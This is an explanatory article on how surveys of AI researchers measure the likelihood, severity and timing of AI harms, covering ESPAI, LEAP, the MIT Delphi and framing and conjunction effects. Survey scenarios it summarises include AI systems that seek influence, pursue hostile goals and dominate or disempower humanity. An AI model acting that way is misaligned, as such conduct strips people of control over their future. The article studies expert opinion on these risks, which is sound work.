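# How surveys ask AI researchers to rate the likelihood, severity and imminence of AI harms

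## What AI risk surveys ask, and what likelihood, severity and imminence mean

AI risk surveys are questionnaires in which people who study, build or govern artificial intelligence judge the harms it might cause. The designer writes a short description of a possible harm, called a scenario, and respondents rate it with a percentage, a date, a ticked box or a word such as "substantial". Thousands of researchers have answered at least one of these surveys, and what they had to judge differs a good deal between surveys.

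False information made with AI, such as a faked video of a politician, shows why the choice of question matters. If asked "How likely is it?", respondents can say it is certain, since people already make such videos. "How bad would it be?" is harder to answer, because most fakes probably do little damage, but one could conceivably swing an election or start a riot. The answer to "How soon?" depends on which kind of fake the respondent has in mind, because ordinary fakes are already here, while one that swings an election may be years off or may never come. When asked "How worried are you?", respondents can consider all of these answers and other things too, such as whether anybody is working on the problem. A researcher could say without contradiction that the harm is certain, usually minor and already happening, and that they are not very worried about it.

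Surveys have asked researchers about false information in several ways. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked in 2023 how much concern its spread deserved over the next thirty years. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked researchers to tick the negative effects they expected AI to have on people's lives, from a list that included disinformation. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts to distribute probability across five levels of damage that false information might do within five years. "Researchers see misinformation as a top risk" could summarise answers to any of these questions, but its meaning would depend on which one was asked.

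### Risk, likelihood, severity and imminence

Likelihood is how probable a respondent thinks a harm is, whether they answer in words or with a number. Severity, which some authors call magnitude, is how much damage the harm would do if it happened, so a respondent can rate an engineered pandemic as extremely severe but very unlikely. Imminence is how soon the respondent expects the harm to happen.

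Official definitions of risk mostly combine likelihood with severity. Article 3 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it in nearly the same way, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard for risk management, defines risk more broadly as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". That effect can be good or bad, and likelihood and consequences are only the usual terms for expressing it. The difference is small in practice, as Saeri and colleagues take the ISO standard as advice to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood.

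For a single outcome, the combination is a multiplication:

$$\text{risk} = \text{probability} \times \text{damage}$$

Multiplying a harm's likelihood by its severity gives its expected loss, so a 10% chance of losing $100 billion and a certain loss of $10 billion both have an expected loss of $10 billion. Most harms could vary in size, so their expected loss is the sum of these products across all possible sizes. The calculation needs a unit of damage, which is easy to find for money or deaths and much harder to find for something like the erosion of democratic norms.

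The formula doesn't include when a harm would happen. Suppose two harms each have a 10% chance of ever happening and would each cost $100 billion, but one would come next year and the other around 2060. Both score $10 billion, though people would have hardly any time to prepare for the first and decades to prepare for the second. The formula can account for time only through the probability, which is incomplete without a period such as "within five years", "this century" or "ever". This period, called the time horizon, sets an outer limit but gives only a rough idea of imminence, since a harm within a five-year horizon might arrive next month or at the end of the fifth year.

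Ordinary language blurs these ideas. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study with 25 leading researchers, counts how many of them placed the automation of AI research among the "most severe and urgent" risks. "Severe" concerns damage and "urgent" concerns time, so the count doesn't show which an interviewee had in mind. "Urgent" is also ambiguous by itself, since a harm that is thirty years away and takes thirty years to prevent is urgent but not imminent.

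"Likelihood" can mean how probable a scenario is or only how it ranks against other scenarios. AI Impacts' catalogue *AI Risk Surveys* (2023) includes a questionnaire sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, 75 of whom replied. Its designers wanted to know which existential catastrophe scenarios these researchers found most likely, and did not try to estimate the probability of any of them. A researcher can rank one scenario as the most likely while thinking all of them improbable, so such a ranking doesn't show the overall level of risk.

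### Scales, averages and wording

On a numerical scale, such as percentages, years or dollars, equal steps mean equal amounts, so going from 10% to 20% adds as much probability as going from 50% to 60%. An ordinal scale puts categories in order, but the distances between them are unknown. The concern scale of Grace and colleagues is ordinal, running from "no concern" through "a little" and "substantial" to "extreme". The answers don't show whether the gap between "substantial" and "extreme" is as wide as the one between "no concern" and "a little". An analyst who codes the categories as 0, 1, 2 and 3 and averages them assumes that all the gaps are equal.

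The severity scale of Saeri and colleagues runs from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), but the categories stand for very unequal amounts of harm. For physical harm, "substantial" means between 1 and 99 casualties, whereas "severe" goes up to a million deaths, a limit about ten thousand times higher.

A survey can summarize numerical answers with the median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, or the mean, which is their sum divided by how many there are. The two can be far apart. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll from 2012 and 2013 that asked for the year by which respondents saw an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical human. The median answer was 2040 and the mean was 2081. No one could pick a year before 2012, but the form allowed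 any year up to 5000, so a few very late answers raised the mean by decades and hardly changed the median. Müller and Bostrom left seven answers of "never" out of both figures, although they could have included them in the median, but not the mean, by counting them as later than any year on the form.

Estimates of unlikely harms are similar, since no answer can be below zero and a few can be very high. If five people answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is 13.4%. A claim about what "the average researcher" believes is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the mean or the median. Some papers use both. Müller and Bostrom, for example, give medians for dates and means for the probabilities of good and bad outcomes.

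Survey answers can also change with the wording or format of a question, even when the matter asked about is the same. This is called a framing effect. Grace and colleagues tested for one by randomly splitting their respondents into two groups. One group received fixed years (usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead) and gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each. The other received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and gave the number of years. People with settled beliefs should give matching answers in either format. In 2023, however, the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. If everyone had answered the same version, either number could have been mistaken for the view of the field.

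### From the early polls to the MIT Delphi

Müller and Bostrom describe a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie published in 1973. Most of the questions were about when computers would reach adult human intelligence and what industry might gain, but one was about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. The answers Michie reported were "negligible", "substantial" and "overwhelming". These form an ordinal scale for "risk" as a whole and don't separate likelihood, severity and timing. Later polls were mostly straw polls at conferences. One in 2009 had 21 respondents and another in 2011 had 35, and both were mainly about dates.

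To reach a broader group, Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. They received 170 responses. The number of people is probably a little lower, because they counted anyone in two groups twice. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" to avoid terms such as "singularity" that respondents might associate with a particular camp. Even so, one expert complained of not knowing what a "typical human" was.

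The last of their four main questions matters most for measuring risk. It asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". This format separates likelihood from severity, because each respondent assigns a probability to each level of outcome. However, the question doesn't specify a date. It also treats AI as a single development, so readers can't tell from the answers whether a respondent had in mind a catastrophe from engineered viruses or one caused by a machine with the wrong goals.

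The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts began in 2016, kept the five-way question and replaced "existential catastrophe" with "e.g. human extinction". It surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences and has run four times. The 2022 round included direct questions about the probability of human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. In 2023 ESPAI began to cover particular harms as well as AI as a whole. The designers added eleven scenarios, including false information, biased systems and worsening inequality, and asked respondents how much concern each one deserved.

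Grace and colleagues describe two other surveys. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the five-way outcome question to authors from two machine-learning conferences. In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics to agree or disagree that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That statement specifies a severity and a time horizon, but "plausibly" is very vague as a likelihood. One respondent might agree at 1% and another only at 30%. In the University College London (UCL) survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question instead of asking for probabilities: "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

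The MIT Delphi study used probabilities again and applied them to one harm at a time. In a Delphi study, experts answer in rounds, see one another's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. Researchers had already used this method to study the future of AI, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a review of 13 such studies from 2014 to 2024. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds on 24 categories of risk, taken from an earlier synthesis of 74 frameworks and 1,725 documented risks. To set priorities among harms, they needed severity and likelihood ratings for each category on a common scale.

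| Survey | Field date | Respondents | What respondents rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–2013 | 170 responses | Dates for high-level machine intelligence; probability of five long-run outcomes |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2016 | 352 | Dates for AI milestones; probability of five long-run outcomes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | Probability of five long-run outcomes |
| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | 327 | Agreement that an AI catastrophe this century is plausible |
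| ESPAI 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | 738 | As in 2016, and the probability of human extinction or similar disempowerment |
| ESPAI 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | 2,778 | As in 2022, and concern about eleven scenarios |
| UCL survey | 20 June to 22 July 2024 | 4,260 | Balance of risks and benefits; harms on a list; greatest single worry |
| ESPAI 2024 | 2024 | 1,580 | Pace of AI progress; nature and impacts of advanced AI |
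| MIT Delphi | Late 2025 | 272 | Severity and likelihood of 24 risks over five years; who is vulnerable and who is responsible; top three concerns |

The respondent numbers for the four ESPAI rounds come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A total in the table can be much larger than the number of people who gave any one rating. ESPAI's designers send most questions to a random fraction of respondents to keep the survey short. In 2023, 1,345 of the 2,778 respondents rated the eleven scenarios. In the MIT Delphi, experts rated severity and likelihood only for risks within their own expertise, but all could choose their top three concerns from the full list.

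Some surveys also ask what should be done. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, describes one that asked researchers whether they favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Their answers depend on their politics and the benefits they expect from AI as well as on the risk, so they are a poor substitute for ratings of likelihood or severity.

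### Why ask AI researchers

Grace and colleagues say they survey AI researchers because researchers know the technology and have watched it develop. They add that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting", and may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors involved. For example, a specialist in image generation can judge well whether a convincing fake image will soon cost nothing to make. But whether the fake changes an election depends on voters, journalists, platforms and courts, which the specialist may understand no better than a layperson does.

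There is some recent evidence on forecasting skill, but it concerns AI capabilities, not harms. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. AI experts did better than superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events), but they too underestimated the pace of progress. Expertise in AI therefore seems to help people forecast what AI will be able to do, but it would be a stretch to infer the same advantage for forecasts of deaths or financial losses, which depend on more than technical progress.

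In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the ESPAI method, the survey's lead author concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, but gives two arguments for collecting them. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about an existential threat, and a survey can test that claim even if every respondent is a bad forecaster. Second, policy depends on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than those of whoever is making the decision.

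O'Donovan and colleagues object to the forecasting itself. They argue that asking researchers for the probability of extinction treats them as if they had privileged access to the future, and hides how uncertain and divided they are. They also urge scepticism towards anyone with a political or financial stake in the technology being assessed, which would include many AI researchers. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, went further. When Müller and Bostrom invited him to take part in their survey, he refused and told them that "even just formulating such a questionnaire is biased". The UCL team still saw a use for surveys other than forecasting. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam values the answers for showing how the people closest to the technology, who also do most to steer it, currently perceive its risks.

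How a survey can be wrong depends on whether it is a study of opinion or a forecast. A study of opinion fails when its respondents are unrepresentative or its questions distort their views, and later events have no bearing on its accuracy. A forecast can be wrong about the world even if the sample is perfectly representative. Müller and Bostrom treated their poll as a study of opinion, writing that the aim was to "gauge the perception". Saeri and colleagues likewise describe their probabilities as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. But they also compare those probabilities with the levels classed as intolerable in risk-governance frameworks, and that comparison is informative only to the extent that the beliefs are roughly right.

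## How a scenario is written and what respondents assume

A designer who wants researchers to judge the risk AI poses to power grids could ask about "a major blackout caused by AI". That phrase doesn't specify the cause, which could be a cyberattack or a fault in the software that balances the grid. It also doesn't specify the actor, who might be a government, a criminal gang or nobody. The outcome is unclear too, because "major" could mean an hour without power in one town or a month without it across a country. Respondents also have to guess the state of the world, such as how capable AI will be and whether grid operators will have improved their defences. If one researcher answers 5% and another 40%, they may disagree about the danger or may have pictured different blackouts.

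A narrower version might read, "Within five years, an attacker uses AI to cut off power to more than a million people for at least a day." Anyone could check in five years whether this had happened. But the scenario no longer covers software faults, so a low likelihood rating wouldn't mean the respondent thinks AI is safe for the grid.

The state of the world that respondents should assume is harder to specify. Those who expect strict new safety laws tend to give lower numbers than those who expect none, even if they agree about the technology. Saeri and colleagues addressed this by describing two policy scenarios to their experts. Müller and Bostrom gave respondents a different assumption, that high-level machine intelligence would exist.

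Overlap between scenarios becomes a problem when an analyst adds up the answers or a survey asks respondents to divide 100% among the scenarios. For example, "Criminals use AI to attack a grid" and "AI worsens a national emergency" could describe the same event. A respondent who judges each scenario separately can correctly count that event under both, so adding the two answers counts it twice.

### The 2020 survey of existential risk scenarios

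Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had to settle all of these matters in August 2020, when they ran the survey of catastrophe scenarios from AI Impacts' catalogue. Of the 135 researchers they invited, 75 replied. Earlier debate had centred on the scenario in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Critics had since attacked that scenario and others had proposed alternatives, mostly in blog posts, so it was no longer clear which scenarios experts found plausible.

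The survey had five scenarios and an option for "other scenarios". Two of the five came from *What failure looks like*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

| Scenario | What happens | What the description rules out |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world, and the future contains very little that people value | – |
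| *What failure looks like*, part 2 | Several AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically; humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future | – |
| *What failure looks like*, part 1 | AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about; humans permanently lose some influence | Cases where either scenario above also occurs |
| War | Humans deliberately fight a war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI | Catastrophes without deliberate human action as their immediate cause |
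| Misuse | One or more actors intentionally use AI to cause a catastrophe | Misuse in a war that AI developments brought about |

Respondents gave each scenario a probability "conditional on an existential catastrophe due to AI having occurred", so they had to imagine that the catastrophe had happened and judge what kind it was. The designers defined "due to AI" broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This included cases where AI was only a major contributing factor, or where humanity survived but used AI so poorly that it fell permanently and drastically short of its potential.

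A reader of the results noticed that if nobody builds advanced AI by 2050 and a nuclear war then destroys civilisation, the survey's definition counts the war as a catastrophe "due to AI" as long as a well-designed AI would have prevented it. The designers replied that they had meant to include such cases and should have said so. They couldn't tell whether respondents had read the definition that way. Some may have counted disasters that AI would have prevented, while others thought only of disasters caused by AI.

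For each of the five named scenarios, the median answer was between 10% and 12.5% and the mean between 15% and 18%. "Other scenarios" had the highest median (20%) and mean (25%). Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind, most of which had no public write-up.

Most respondents had strong opinions, but these cancelled out in the means, which were close to the 16.7% that an even split among six options would give. Of the respondents, 96% gave 10% or less to at least one scenario, and 64% did so for at least three. Every scenario also had at least one respondent who put it at 70% or more. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at or below 5% and a quarter were at or above 20%.

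The specialists who responded disagreed with one another and had little confidence in their own answers. Their median confidence rating was 2, on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6 (as certain as about the odds of a fair die).

### What a conditional probability leaves out

To get from these answers to the probability of any one scenario, one also needs the probability that an AI catastrophe happens at all:

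$$P(\text{scenario}) = P(\text{catastrophe}) \times P(\text{scenario} \mid \text{catastrophe})$$

The survey asked for the last term, in which the vertical bar means "given that". If two researchers both answer 12% for misuse, but one thinks an AI catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and the other thinks 50%, the first puts the risk of catastrophic misuse at 0.12% and the second at 6%.

A scenario's share of the total risk can even fall while its own risk rises. Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field, but they may not have become less worried about it. Someone who once gave it 40% of a 5% total risk (2% overall) and now gives it 15% of a 20% total risk (3% overall) has lowered its share and become more worried. The designers similarly noted that respondents may only have come to see other scenarios as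 more likely to happen first.

The format does show relative likelihood. A respondent who gives war 30% and misuse 10% thinks a catastrophe through war is three times as likely as one through misuse, whatever the overall risk. This is enough to decide which scenarios deserve more study, which was one of the survey's purposes.

### Added detail can make a story seem more probable

Each detail a designer adds to a scenario rules out some of the ways it could come true. A blackout caused by criminals, for example, can't be more probable than a blackout caused by anyone. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge the more detailed scenario to be more probable.

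In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment, students read about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. When asked which was more probable, 85% of 142 students chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". The first can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

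In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman ran another experiment, closer to a risk survey, with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. One group judged the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other judged the probability of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The average answer (a geometric mean, which limits the pull of very high answers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion gave the analysts a reason for the suspension, which made the combined scenario easier to believe even though it was less likely than the suspension alone.

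Neither group saw the other's question, so nobody could notice the contradiction. Respondents to an AI survey are usually in the same position. A scenario in which AI helps a terrorist group engineer a virus that causes a pandemic might well get higher ratings than one in which AI contributes to a pandemic in an unspecified way.

The same problem affects long scenarios about how advanced AI might develop. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, proponents of such scenarios argue that when milestones are specific, critics have to say which step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that a scenario can be implausible even if each step is plausible. Arithmetic supports the sceptics' point, since five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, have only a 33% chance of all happening. But detail may help people argue about a scenario while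 making them worse at judging its probability, so both sides could be right.

### Splitting a harm can raise its total

Designers also have to decide whether to ask about a harm as a whole or in parts. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler asked 120 Stanford students about causes of death in the United States. Some estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and their mean answer was 58%. Others estimated the parts separately, giving 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes. These add up to 73%, although both groups judged the same deaths.

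Tversky and Koehler called this unpacking. They argued that people's judgments depend on how an event is described, and that naming a part reminds them of cases they would otherwise overlook or makes those cases more prominent. Splitting doesn't necessarily make the total more accurate. Natural causes account for more than 90% of American deaths, so the students' higher total for natural causes was closer to the truth. But their total for unnatural causes also rose, from 32% to 53%, even further from the truth.

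This could also happen in an AI survey that uses the blackout scenario. One group of respondents might give a 20% chance that an AI-assisted attack will cut power to a million people within five years. A second group instead estimates three probabilities: that such an attack will happen and the first one will be carried out by a government, by a criminal group, or by anybody else. The three possibilities cover every attacker without overlapping, so the answers should add up to 20%. If unpacking has about the same effect as it did for natural deaths, the second group might answer 9%, 7% and 9%, a total of 25%.

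Splitting the blackout into three items would also lower its ranking, even though the total of the estimates goes up. If the survey includes another harm that respondents put at 15%, the blackout ranks above it as a single item, but none of the three parts does. In a long list of narrow harms, one kind of danger can therefore look small to a reader who only looks at the top of the list, even if it looks large when its entries are added up.

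Respondents to the 2020 survey divided the probability of a single catastrophe among six options, so splitting a scenario into several options couldn't raise the total. It could still have moved probability from one kind of scenario to another. Three of the options were about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total, exactly what an even split would have produced. If those three had been combined into one option alongside war, misuse and "other", an even split would have given it 25%. Researchers may have thought that such systems account for half the risk, but the survey used only one version of the form, so we can't tell how much the layout contributed.

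### Objections to what ESPAI assumes

The 2020 survey covered only catastrophes, and most of its respondents studied them. ESPAI asks AI researchers in general about catastrophe, and some of them object to its assumptions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes two researchers' reactions to the 2023 round.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence, which not every researcher accepts. In his view, almost any answers to such questions could support alarming conclusions. He also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully, and noted that nobody asks them to back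 up their predictions.

The assumption that such machines will exist does less harm in the question than its omission does in reports. A researcher might think there is a 40% chance that the machines will ever exist and, if they do, a 10% chance that the long-run outcome is extremely bad. The researcher's overall probability of that outcome is 4%, so an article that reports it as 10% has left out the assumption. Dietterich's claim that almost any answers could alarm people goes too far, since a field that overwhelmingly answered 0% would be reassuring. But researchers who think the machines are impossible have to imagine that they exist or leave the question blank. ESPAI's direct questions about extinction don't require this assumption, so his objection is weaker there.

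Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encourages speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He said the scenarios were also unclear about what the AI could do and when. He called such vague notions dangerous because they distract from more urgent, existing problems.

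Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned about existential risk, and that at least one survey should ask. She didn't want this to crowd out everything else, and said that different concerns "all add together" as reasons to be careful. This is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't address van Erven's complaint about the missing mechanism.

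Naming a mechanism also has drawbacks. A question about extinction through an engineered virus leaves out every other route, yet its vividness might raise the answers anyway. A list of mechanisms would need an "other" option. In the 2020 survey that option had the highest median, so a list without it would have missed much of what specialists were worried about. A question that gives only the outcome covers every route, including those that nobody has described. But as van Erven points out, nobody can check the reasoning behind an answer to such a question or tell which safeguards would help. Asking for the total first and the mechanisms afterwards would provide both full coverage and this detail, but would make the survey longer.

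### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks respondents to explain their forecasts in writing. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys, in which a panel of 339 experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey. LEAP's scenarios are very detailed, but one of its questions still caused a dispute about what the answers meant.

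The question described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes. In the "moderate" scenario, AI can do almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the "rapid" scenario, no human freelance programmer can outperform AI, and it can write a Pulitzer-quality novel and do years of research in months or less. In the report, released on 10 November 2025, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario and a 28% chance for the slow one.

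Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, first objected that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, which left respondents who expected AI to stall with no lower option. One of the report's authors replied that the question was which scenario would be the best match, so a world with less progress would still count as "slow". He added that some panelists, unlike Bouchard, thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

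The reply is correct, but it means that the 28% is not the probability of the events in the slow scenario. If AI had stopped improving in 2025, "slow" would have been the best match even if no robot ever unloaded a dishwasher. The rapid scenario has a similar problem. It combines many achievements and could be the best match in 2030 even if several of them hadn't happened, so the probability that all of them happen must be lower than the probability that "rapid" is the best match. The author accepted that the report should have made clear that the figures were about the best match.

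A more serious problem was that the panelists had predicted shares of a vote, not probabilities. For the original question, they estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as "best matching the general level of AI progress". The institute planned to check these predictions by asking the panel in December 2030. As Bouchard pointed out, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

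The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found three different versions of the same question in the report. The survey asked what share of the panel would choose a scenario. A footnote described this as the probability that the panel would choose the scenario, while the main text presented the answers as the probability that the scenario would occur.

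An example close to one of titotal's shows how far apart the answers can be. An expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it anyway if it doesn't. The average share she should expect is

$$0.23 \times 85\% + 0.77 \times 20\% \approx 35\%$$

The most likely share, however, is 20%, because she thinks rapid progress probably won't happen. She could therefore honestly answer 23%, 35% or 20%, depending on how she understood the question. According to titotal, the institute's scoring rule rewards the average, 35%. The average share equals the probability only in special cases, such as when she expects the panel to be unanimous and always right.

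Probably few panelists worked this out. The question and its scenarios ran to more than three pages, and titotal mentions a superforecaster who admitted misreading it. The instructions added to the confusion by asking for a forecast of other people's votes and then telling respondents to "select which scenario, in sum, you feel best represents your views", which is a different task.

The institute asked about votes so that it could score the forecasts. In 2030 people may disagree about which scenario came true, but anyone can count how many panelists chose each one. Ezra Karger, one of the report's authors, also argued that the format separates a stubborn panelist's own opinion from what that person expects the others to say. titotal agreed that scoreable questions are valuable, but replied that a single number can't separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel. One expert might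 answer 50% because rapid progress seems as likely as not, and another because the panelists seem likely to vote at random. titotal proposed asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a question about the panel that the institute could score.

By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. It now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will choose "rapid" as the closest match. That sentence is now accurate, but the correction doesn't show which question each panelist had in mind. Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, and titotal accepted that it didn't invalidate the other results.

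*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used the same three scenarios but asked economists and other groups for the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match in 2030. On average, economists gave 38.6% to slow, 47.4% to moderate and 14.0% to rapid progress. AI industry and policy professionals gave rapid progress 16.1%. Both figures for rapid progress are well below LEAP's 23%. One would expect LEAP's figure to be higher if its panelists had predicted votes, since some people may vote for "rapid" even when progress is slower. But the two studies had different respondents, so the wording may not have caused the gap.

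LEAP's later questions have moved closer to probabilities. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes the survey of April and May 2026, in which panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert answered 80%. The answer is now clearly a probability, and the institute can still settle the question by counting votes, but the forecast is still about the panel as well as about AI.

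## Asking how much concern a harm deserves

ESPAI's 2023 round asked respondents to rate how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved in the next thirty years, on the four-point scale from "no concern" to "extreme concern". It did not ask for probabilities or dates for these scenarios. A concern rating takes seconds to give, and it works even for harms that are hard to count, such as people struggling to find meaning in their lives.

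Grace and colleagues list the five scenarios that most often received a rating of "substantial" or "extreme" from the 1,345 respondents:

| Scenario | "Substantial" or "extreme" concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
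| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI systems worsen economic inequality by mostly benefiting certain people | 71% |

Two of the other six were about AI systems with the wrong goals, which either cause a catastrophe or reduce humans' role in making decisions. Another two were about the automation of nearly all work, which leaves most people economically powerless or short of meaning in their lives. The last two were about biased AI systems that make unjust situations worse, and people spending less time with each other because they spend it with AI. More than 30% of respondents said each of these deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Respondents could also add their own scenario. Only 115 did, and a quarter of them thought it deserved little or no concern.

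AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 round gives no figures for these scenarios.

Respondents could give all eleven scenarios the same rating, so the percentages show how many researchers take each harm seriously, not which one they would deal with first. The ranking also depends on how the analyst combines the ratings. Adding "substantial" and "extreme" together gives them equal weight and puts dangerous groups (73%) above inequality (71%). Grace and colleagues sorted their chart of the full results "from most to least extreme concern", which puts inequality above dangerous groups.

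### Three harms with the same rating

Grace and colleagues acknowledge that respondents might find a scenario concerning because it is "especially disastrous, or especially likely, or both", and that their results can't show which. An example with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a researcher considers three harms and measures the damage in money.

| Harm | Chance within thirty years | Damage if it happens | Expected loss | When |
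|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud with faked voices | 100% | $20 billion | $20 billion | Already happening |
| Release of an engineered virus | 1% | $2 trillion | $20 billion | Could be any year |
| Faulty AI blacks out a continent | 10% | $200 billion | $20 billion | Not before 2045 |

A researcher who rates harms by expected loss would give all three the same rating, perhaps "substantial". Fraud would get that rating because it is certain to happen, even though the losses are fairly small. The virus is very unlikely, but it would be ruinous. The two call for different responses. Banks can try a series of measures against fraud and see from their losses which ones work. Nobody can test safeguards against the virus this way, since it will probably never be released whether or not they work.

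The blackout also raises the question of timing. Two researchers who agree on its likelihood, damage and date might still rate it differently. One might lower the rating to "a little" because grid operators have about two decades to prepare. Another might keep it at "substantial" because 2045 falls within the thirty years.

The thirty-year limit is also ambiguous, at least as Grace and colleagues describe the question, because it could apply to the harm or to the concern. A catastrophe expected in 2060 would deserve no concern if the limit applies to the harm, but it might deserve a lot if the limit applies to the concern, because the time to prevent it is before 2053.

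The scenarios also differ in what they leave respondents to judge. By October 2023, AI had already made it easy to spread false information, so hardly anyone could doubt that scenario's likelihood. Its description doesn't say how much damage follows, so respondents mainly had to judge severity. The scenario about a powerful AI system whose goals are "not set right" says that the system causes a catastrophe, which mostly settles the severity, so respondents mainly had to judge likelihood. A higher rating for false information therefore doesn't mean that researchers expect it to do more damage.

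How much concern a harm deserves also depends on whether concern would do any good now. ESPAI's separate questions about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell show how far this can differ from importance. Russell argued that a highly advanced AI system would carry out requests to the letter, even when the result isn't what people had in mind. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. If ESPAI had asked only how much concern Russell's problem deserved, some respondents would probably have answered based on its importance and others based on the value of working on it now.

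### The UCL survey's list and open question

The UCL survey asked about harms in two other ways. The first was a list on which respondents ticked the ways AI "could have a negative impact on people's lives". O'Donovan and colleagues took the list from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey of the British public, to compare researchers' answers with the public's. Both groups most often ticked the same three harms: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Researchers' fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction, and the public's was worse customer service.

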